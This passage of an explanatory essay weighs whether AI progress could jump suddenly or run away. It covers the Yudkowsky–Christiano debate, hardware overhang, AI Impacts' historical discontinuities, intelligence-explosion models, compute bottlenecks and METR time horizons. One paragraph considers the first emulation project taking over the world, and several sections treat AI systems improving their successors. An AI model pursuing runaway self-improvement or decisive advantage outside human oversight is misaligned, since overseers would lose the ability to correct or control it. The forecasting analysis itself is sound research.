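2. Humans can build reactors and spacecraft, and chimpanzees can build nothing remotely comparable.
3. Somewhere near the human level, then, a modest change in design can bring an enormous gain in power.
4. AI researchers might make a similar change.

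According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the planet. The essay also scales evolutionary time to the history of AI research, in a comparison it describes as forced. The last seven million years are 1.4% of the 500 million since complex animals spread, and 1.4% of the roughly 70 years of AI research is one year.

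Christiano replied that natural selection had not favoured technological ability. A chimpanzee's success depends on surviving and reproducing among other chimpanzees, so a few simple changes that would have made it a much better engineer might have gone unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so they would adopt such changes as soon as they found them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales leap when it finally opens one, but few companies would go so long without one.

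Yudkowsky thought this missed what the breadth of human ability shows about minds. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping flint and outwitting rivals, yet the same brains later mastered metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concluded that a fairly small set of changes to an ape's brain must have improved ability in many fields at once. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default without explaining why AI in particular should follow it.

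Christiano's reply also relies on researchers noticing simple, powerful changes, an assumption that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions. Researchers sometimes miss such changes. Convolutional neural networks, the type used in AlexNet, dated from the 1980s, but most computer vision specialists paid them little attention until 2012.

In *New report*, his 2013 announcement of a paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky suggests that human ancestors evolved larger brains because better wiring had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. The growth in neuron counts therefore doesn't directly measure how much intelligence a larger brain adds, and developers can't use it to predict how capable a larger model will be.

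It is also unclear how much of the human advantage over apes comes from individual brains. AI Impacts points out that it may have come mainly from language and other ways of sharing innovations. A person who grew up without any inherited knowledge would make little progress towards building a nuclear reactor. If culture made most of the difference, language models have already received much of the benefit, because they are trained on centuries of human writing. The leap in the evolutionary argument would then be one that AI has already made, through ordinary training over several generations of models.

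### A hardware surplus

Yudkowsky used the term "resource overhang" for resources that build up behind a locked door until somebody opens it. For AI, the argument is:

1. Computers keep improving while researchers lack the right program.
2. The right program may need much less computing power than developers have by the time they find it.
3. The first AGI could therefore run very fast, or in very large numbers, straight away.

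The size of the surplus depends on how late the program is. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every T years, and the program arrives d years after somebody could first have afforded to run it, then:

surplus = 2^(d/T)

If the doubling time is two years, then after a 20-year delay a developer could run 1,024 copies for what one would originally have cost. After a two-year delay, the developer could run only two.

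The economist James Miller, in a guest post for the 2008 debate, explained why the delay might be short. He imagined a group waiting until $300 million was just enough to run the first emulated human mind. By renting computers for about a thousand hours instead of buying them, the group could use perhaps $3 billion worth of hardware, but the mind might still need ten seconds for one second of human thought. A race to be first thus uses up the surplus computing power. AI Impacts makes the related point that if extra hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using a great deal of it before they reach AGI.

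Much as Miller expected, developers of large models spent heavily on computing power years before anyone said they had AGI. A smaller surplus remains because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten, it can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends, though these mostly replace copies of a slightly worse model.

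A much more efficient method would create a bigger hardware surplus. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, a sudden thousandfold improvement would equal 6.3 years of progress, and every data centre built for the old method could run the new one. Such an improvement is at least conceivable, since the human brain uses only about 20 watts. The hardware argument therefore depends on the missing-idea argument, and today's spending on data centres would increase the effect of a decisive insight if one came.

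### Copying a finished design

Brain emulation would involve scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in *Discontinuous paths*, compares this to stealing a technology. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people might improve their lock-picking tools for years and get nothing, until one slightly better tool opened the lock and gave them the whole technology.

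In the same way, the argument goes:

1. The human brain is a working design for general intelligence.
2. Engineers could copy it without knowing why it works, given good enough scans and models of its parts.
3. A copy that isn't quite good enough may be useless.
4. Steady progress in scanning could therefore produce a sudden jump from no artificial minds to human-level ones.

Grace saw emulation as an unusual case and asked why so many people also expected a jump from human-designed AI, for entirely different reasons. It would be a strange coincidence if both routes led to a jump.

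Hanson expected emulations to be the first human-level machines, but he didn't think their developers would take over the world. Carl Shulman, another guest in the debate, disagreed, arguing that the first project to make cost-effective emulations could keep the method secret and rent hardware to run more of them while its rivals still had to hire people. If the first emulation were slow and extremely expensive, as in Miller's scenario, everyone would have more warning.

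So far, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. Like emulation, training on human writing copies something from people that no one fully understands, but even a poor copy can be useful. A model that writes mediocre prose or code has some value, which grows as the model improves. The lock in Grace's analogy has been opening gradually. Emulation could still advance suddenly, but by then AI would probably have passed human level in most fields.

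### Large jumps in the history of technology

One way to test these arguments is to check how often other technologies have advanced suddenly. AI Impacts collected examples of progress that people thought might be discontinuous, chose a measure for each, such as building height or message speed, and estimated the earlier rate of progress. It also asked the public for examples, offering $50 to $500 for strong ones, according to Discover.

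AI Impacts calculated the size of each jump like this:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly gain − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, researchers do the same calculation with logarithms.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them. In 12, at least one jump was worth more than a century and clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events caused these large, clear jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them one by one:

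| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electricity replaced ships |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A better cable after the first one failed |
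| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Range mattered more than accuracy |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft at last had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | New design theory, valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | Nuclear energy replaced chemical energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | A missile must fly very fast to go that far |
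| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

Very few of these jumps resemble the discovery of a missing idea. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger one for four decades. The Paris Gun was an inaccurate weapon that the German army used to frighten Parisians. In both cases, somebody paid for an extreme that others didn't want. AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend in individual features of products, such as a ship's size, compared with 0.7 per trend in other measures.

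Four of the ten events involved crossing the Atlantic. Before the flight of 1919, aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best ocean liners a few years later, but it couldn't fly nearly far enough to cross the ocean. By the time aircraft could cross non-stop, they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the record on one day.

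### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons produced the largest of the ten jumps, and they come closest to what believers in a leap have in mind. According to Grace, explosives went from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT, counting the weight of the whole bomb. That increase, from 2 to 4,500, is 11.1 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. With more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years.

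The figure depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. If explosives had instead gained a steady 1.5 units every thousand years, the same bomb would represent about three million years of progress. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but the jump is enormous on any reasonable assumption.

Nuclear explosives, however, were not obviously cheaper than TNT at first. An early bomb cost about $335 million to produce in 2014 dollars and exploded with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out at $16,750 a ton. TNT had cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. Including development costs raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000 a ton for the nine bombs built by 1946. AI Impacts warns that the data are weak and that the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. A US plan from 2013 implied about $400 a ton, so the large savings seem to have come later.

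This supports the idea that value changes more smoothly than technical performance, but only up to a point, because cost per ton leaves out most of what made the atomic bomb important in 1945. Delivering 20,000 tons of conventional bombs would have taken at least 2,000 fully loaded B-29 bombers, while the atomic bomb needed one.

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) proposes that a gap in nature caused the sudden jump in explosive power. Nuclear reactions release roughly 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and almost nothing lies in between. Engineers could not have worked their way up through explosives 10, 100 and 1,000 times as powerful as TNT, because they had no materials with those energies. AI Impacts thinks this gap explains the jump better than the chain reaction does. Yudkowsky's analogy would hold only if minds had a similar gap, with no useful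 designs in the middle. The models of the past decade seem to have filled in much of the range below human ability. It is harder to say whether there is a gap above it.

### What the sample can show about AI

AI Impacts chose its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the 32% that had a large, clear one is a loose upper limit for similar technologies, not an estimate for technology in general. A technology's fame is also a poor guide to whether it jumped. According to a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate attempt at a base rate, eight of its technologies are also on AI Impacts' list. It lists nearly all eight as plausible big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

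The base rate also depends on whether one counts by time or by progress. Large, clear jumps occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, which would give a technology roughly a 3% chance of one in the next 30 years. But these jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in the sample. If reaching human-level AI were like reaching any other level on one of these trends, there would be about a 14% chance of getting there in a large jump. The 14% figure seems more relevant to AI, which progresses quickly, though the choice of trends probably makes it too high.

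Neither number transfers neatly to effective compute, which grows so fast that even a sudden hundredfold gain would equal only two years of progress.

AlexNet shows that an important insight can look small on a particular measure. In the ImageNet contest, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4% in 2012. That was about four years of progress in one, measured against a very short trend, so AI Impacts didn't count it as even a ten-year discontinuity. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AlexNet turned the field towards neural networks, and its main effect was on the progress that followed.

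That pattern is common in the historical data. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the first high-temperature superconductors, for example, the record temperature began rising by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace treats the connection as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, anyone who sees a jump in AI should expect progress to be faster afterwards than it was before.

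### What could still leap

The transformer may be the closest AI has come to the missing idea. It is fairly simple, and it works for text, images and much else. Yet it didn't produce AGI when it appeared, because developers still had to gather the data and computing power to train ever larger versions. A general method can therefore arrive without a sudden leap, which greatly weakens the argument that a single insight would cause such a leap. But the transformer may not be the last important idea, and the next one may need less hardware.

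The most plausible leap of this kind would resemble the Atlantic flight. A rival way of training AI might improve quickly for years while some weakness, such as an inability to handle long tasks, kept it out of serious use. Suppose it starts a thousand times less effective than the standard method but improves a hundredfold a year, while the standard method improves tenfold. It catches up after three years. If the weakness lasts one more year, the new method is ten times as effective as the standard one when it enters use.

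Grace notes that an observer who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump of 1957, because missiles were improving faster than aircraft and would need a minimum speed to cross an ocean. Observers might also be able to predict a jump in AI if researchers publish how well new methods do at small scale. A laboratory that kept its results secret could surprise everyone else, though its own staff would have expected the jump.

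## Could AI that improves AI run away?

AI that improves AI could run away if each gain added enough research capacity to bring the next gain sooner. A long series of small improvements would be enough, without any single large discovery, provided they kept coming faster. But research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so AI would run away only if the added research capacity more than made up for the growing difficulty.

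Researchers usually study this as a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating on its own while computer hardware and human research staff stay fixed. Holding those two fixed separates the feedback from AI improving AI from the effects of spending more money. The feedback would also be quickest in software, since a laboratory can use a better program almost at once but usually has to wait years for factories to produce better chips.

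### Good, Solomonoff and seed AI

In 1965, I. J. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this assumes the process can repeat. Good's premises lead to only one better machine, but an explosion needs a long series of them, and it won't happen if each takes longer to design than the last.

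Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, worked out such a chain in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on them take over all the research that keeps the doubling going. After the first doubling these researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

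Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes growth would actually become infinite. He thinks such formulas may describe a period of very fast growth, but must stop applying once growth reaches some limit.

Solomonoff's researchers improved chips. Yudkowsky instead proposed a "seed AI", a program that improves its own design. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to his writings of 2001 and 2007. He meant that the program would get better at improving itself, not just better at a task. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, illustrates the difference. An optimising compiler can compile itself and then run faster, but the faster version produces exactly the same instructions as the old one, so a second round gains nothing.

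In 2026, AI systems write code, run experiments and prepare training data for their successors, while people still do part of the work. This is less direct than a program editing itself, but Ord counts all of it as recursive self-improvement, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

### Easy gains and harder tasks

Hanson objected to the feedback argument in a 1998 reply to Vinge. He described an artificial engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard, the engineer finishes it a little sooner each time, and its intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time, which is 1,010 days if the first step takes ten. But if each step is 2% harder than the one before, each takes about 1% longer, and the engineer keeps slowing down.

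Hanson thought improvement in practice usually slows because people pick the easiest gains first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. For decades, computers had in effect made engineers much smarter, yet Moore's law had not sped up because chips had become harder to design. He added that a one-time fall in the cost of thinking would raise output once without permanently raising its growth rate.

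The chip engineers are his best example, but their tools helped with only part of the job, and a better chip didn't double the number of engineers. If automated researchers did the whole job, doubling their efficiency would double the workforce.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a fuller version of the objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the hypothesis requires sustained, extraordinary growth, and that its defenders, including Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, haven't supplied enough evidence for such a strong claim. He expects growth to be limited because good ideas become harder to find, one component that is hard to improve can hold back all the others, and physical resources are finite. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess.

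The chess argument is the weakest of these because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. As Ord explains, a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. If a program gains 400 rating points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Diminishing returns are a more serious objection because they concern how much work the next improvement takes, which researchers can try to measure.

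### Returns to research effort

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, centres on the returns to research effort, r, which compares the growth of the workforce with the growing difficulty of research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If a field has used 1,000 researcher-years and another 1,000 would make its software four times as efficient, r is 2.

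Suppose that AI does all the research, hardware is fixed and no two researchers duplicate each other's work. The speed of the loop then follows in four steps:

1. Doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency r times, so one doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it.
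3. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers.
4. The time a doubling takes is the amount of research divided by the number of researchers.

Putting these together gives:

time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/r)

When r is exactly 1, the extra work and the extra workers cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, doublings get shorter; below 1, they get longer. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient, go like this:

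| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 100% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 96% | 8 months | 8 years |
| 2 | 71% | 16 days | 3.3 years |

An r of 1.07 counts as an explosion in the mathematical sense, because infinitely many doublings would fit into about 23 years, but the first ten would take eight years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, ten doublings take only 6.3 years without an explosion, though that progress depends on ever more staff and hardware.

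The length of the first doubling can matter more than r. If it takes one month instead of 12, ten doublings at an r of 0.8 take about two years, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. That is much faster than the eight-year "explosion".

A very short first doubling is conceivable, because full automation could enlarge the workforce abruptly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a rough estimate of the increase. It estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day, and that one researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. That would be equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million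 to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes that AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than today's systems, and it includes computing power that OpenAI currently uses to serve customers. Twenty million researchers would also get in one another's way far more than a few thousand do.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over a past period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published figures. The central estimates are 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. The uncertainty ranges for chess and vision include values above and below 1. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is barely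 above 1 at its low end.

Chan and colleagues calculate from such figures that, after full automation, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half if r held up and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their calculation assumes that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the start.

Their calculation is more optimistic than the simple rule above, even for the same r. It uses an average in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. Most economic models assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate, because people repeat each other's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the rate, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

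Chan and colleagues give several reasons the true r might differ from the estimates. The estimates all come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may have come from bigger machines. In that case, the estimates would be too high for a world with fixed hardware. On the other hand, they could be too low, because most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and treat a cleverer researcher as merely equivalent to several ordinary ones.

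### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, thinks this last assumption leaves out half of the problem. If only the total amount of research labour counted, a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides AI progress into capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

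Efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion, because the tasks that only people can do slow down the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, if AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited computing power raises a laboratory's output to only about six times what its human staff could achieve alone. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times.

Greater capability alone isn't enough for AI to run away either, because AI that can attempt every task still has a fixed amount of computing power to spread among them. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power to do the work of another 1,000, it never gets more than 2,000 researchers' worth of work, however many tasks AI can do.

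An explosion therefore requires the returns on both to exceed 1. Efficiency returns are r as defined above, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns measure how fast the limit set by human-only tasks rises as research accumulates. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
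| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

The efficiency figure compares yearly growth of about 2.5-fold in what computing power achieves with about 2.4-fold in research staff. For capability, Tadepalli starts from time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. He credits 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research still left to people. This assumes that length is what makes a task hard, but choosing a promising research direction might take an expert one afternoon and still be the last thing AI learns to do well.

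The 49% is the share of simulations that had an explosion, given ranges Tadepalli chose to span weak and conflicting evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency would be the bottleneck, since it gave the lower returns in 80% of simulations. Estimates of recent efficiency growth run from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

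The central case is also sensitive to small changes. In Tadepalli's model, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent the explosion, and even at 1.07 the acceleration would be gentle.

His model includes only the computing power that runs automated researchers. It doesn't limit the computing power for training new AI systems or running experiments, and either limit could stop an explosion that the equations allow. Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. In the model, AI never quite takes over all research, and AI with better judgement than any human scientist counts only as more efficient labour.

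### Would computing power run short?

Automated researchers would need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. Whether a shortage of experiments would stop them depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and firms respond by using 2% more computing per employee, the elasticity is 2. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, while those with an elasticity below 1 are complements, so the scarcer one limits output.

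In a hypothetical laboratory that gives equal weight to thinking and experiments, the amount of thinking grows a hundredfold while computing power for experiments stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of extra thinking would make it double.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite answers from the same 27 observations.

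Measuring experiments by raw computing power gave an elasticity of 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms had bought much more of it per employee, as one would expect if machines could stand in for people.

They then measured experiments by how many near-frontier ones a firm could run, meaning tests close in size to its largest models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. The models had grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The firms still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, probably because they couldn't do without it.

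The choice between the two depends on whether results from small experiments predict what will work in large models. If they do, automated researchers could save computing power by designing better small tests. If they don't, fixed hardware allows only a fixed number of useful experiments, and more efficient algorithms don't help because they improve the experiments and the frontier models in the same proportion.

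The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which is a particular problem for the estimate that depends on that number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

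There is stronger evidence that past software gains depended on growing hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that only about 2.6-fold of this was independent of scale. Most of the rest came from changes, such as the transformer, that help mainly in large models. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would need a different kind of improvement from the kind that produced most of their past gains. Automated researchers might find it, but the historical values of r are a poor guide to how quickly they would.

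### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, avoid assuming that AI has already taken over all the research. They ask whether the existing loop sustains itself, and they get the answer by multiplying three links:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Because the links multiply, one weak link can offset strong ones. The group puts the return to research at about 1. It measures capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests, which makes the last link about 6.5. For AI improvement to run away, the middle link must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index must make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

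So far the gain has been nearer 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues get this figure by spreading a fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic engineers reported in a survey over a 16-point rise between early 2025 and mid-2026. Gains of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. The survey figure is probably too high, so the true gain may be even further below 15%, though the group expects that newer models add more per point than older ones did.

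The 15% threshold is less certain than it looks because it is based on an assumed return to research of 1. If the return were 1.89, the central estimate of r for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a 9% gain would already exceed it. If the return were 0.83, the threshold would rise to more than 18%. Better estimates of how much AI helps engineers won't settle the question while the return to research remains so uncertain.

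Even a loop that passes the test might pass it only briefly. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. Progress is rapid for a while and then almost stops, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They think spurts are likely, since AI helps most with work that a computer can check easily, such as making existing programs run faster.

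Even if software improvements can't sustain the loop on fixed hardware, revenue from better AI can buy more chips and data, which produce still better AI. This takes longer than improving software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a related argument from growth rates. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the AI and human totals are similar, overall research effort would grow far faster than it does now, even if each round of AI progress brought diminishing returns.

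### How long one round takes

The doubling rule treats feedback as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A laboratory has to design a model, train it and put it to work before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If every round takes three months, only 40 rounds fit into a decade, and 40 finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large they are.

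Rounds probably won't shrink that far. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than three months, they would take 24, 12 and 6 months, and then 3 months each. Efficiency would then grow 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but steady.

A hard takeoff, one that lasts hours to weeks, therefore requires more than an explosion in general. To fit ten doublings into a week, at one doubling a round, each round could last only about 17 hours. Laboratories would have to avoid long training runs. Some loops are quick enough, such as an AI rewriting the scaffold (the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues are more open to workarounds, including repeatedly improving a model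 after its main training, but they have no direct evidence of how far these could go.

Ord thinks an explosion might pass through several stages. Progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers sustain, then accelerate as AI shortened each round of improvement. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would continue at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off as AI approached some ceiling. That ceiling might be the best that neural networks can do, or the best that anyone can do with silicon chips or the available training data, rather than the limit of intelligence.

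It would be hard to tell at the time which of these stages had begun. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economic models would suggest a curve heading for infinity. Ord shows that the same pattern can continue indefinitely without the curve ever reaching infinity. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly warns that, in experiments where AI systems improve their own methods, gains over a few generations don't establish that acceleration will last, and a bigger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one quicker.

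### From faster AI research to superintelligence

Tom Reed argued in May 2026 that automated AI research need not produce general superintelligence. The mathematics is compatible with that conclusion. In most of these models efficiency explodes, and Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. The equations describe a growing number of AI researchers of a given quality, and concluding that the researchers also get better requires an extra assumption.

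Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a program. When nobody can reliably score the answers, performance may level off no matter how many attempts the model makes.

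AI research is unusually well suited to this kind of learning. An agent can change a training method, run it and measure whether training got faster. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to grow for the feedback loop to accelerate. AI could improve quickly at mathematics and programming while improving slowly at messier work. Such a system would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in practically every field.

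The separation between narrow and broad progress might not last. People learn many skills from a few examples, while AI usually needs far more. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system working only to raise its test scores might discover how to learn from as few examples as people do. Narrow progress would then quickly become broad, and the feedback loop itself would have produced a decisive insight.

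## Has AI progress been smooth, and is it speeding up?

On the broadest measures, AI progress has been fairly smooth since 2019, but it jumped a little and then continued at a faster rate after reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up again since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI's own contribution to research. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, though, and the best-known measure has become unreliable for the newest models.

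### METR's time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed measuring an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
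2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) derives the 80% horizon from the same curve as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

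An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so its β was about 0.8. The curve gives it a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 100-hour task.

A task's difficulty depends on more than its length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, as a new employee would, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

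Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values that METR's data file contained in October 2026, with 95% ranges for the 50% horizon:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
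| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Even the ranking of models depends on the reliability required. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% reliability, but a shorter one at 80%.

In their original paper, Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's current fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with a range of 104 to 158. Over a year, the older rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and the newer one by 7.1.

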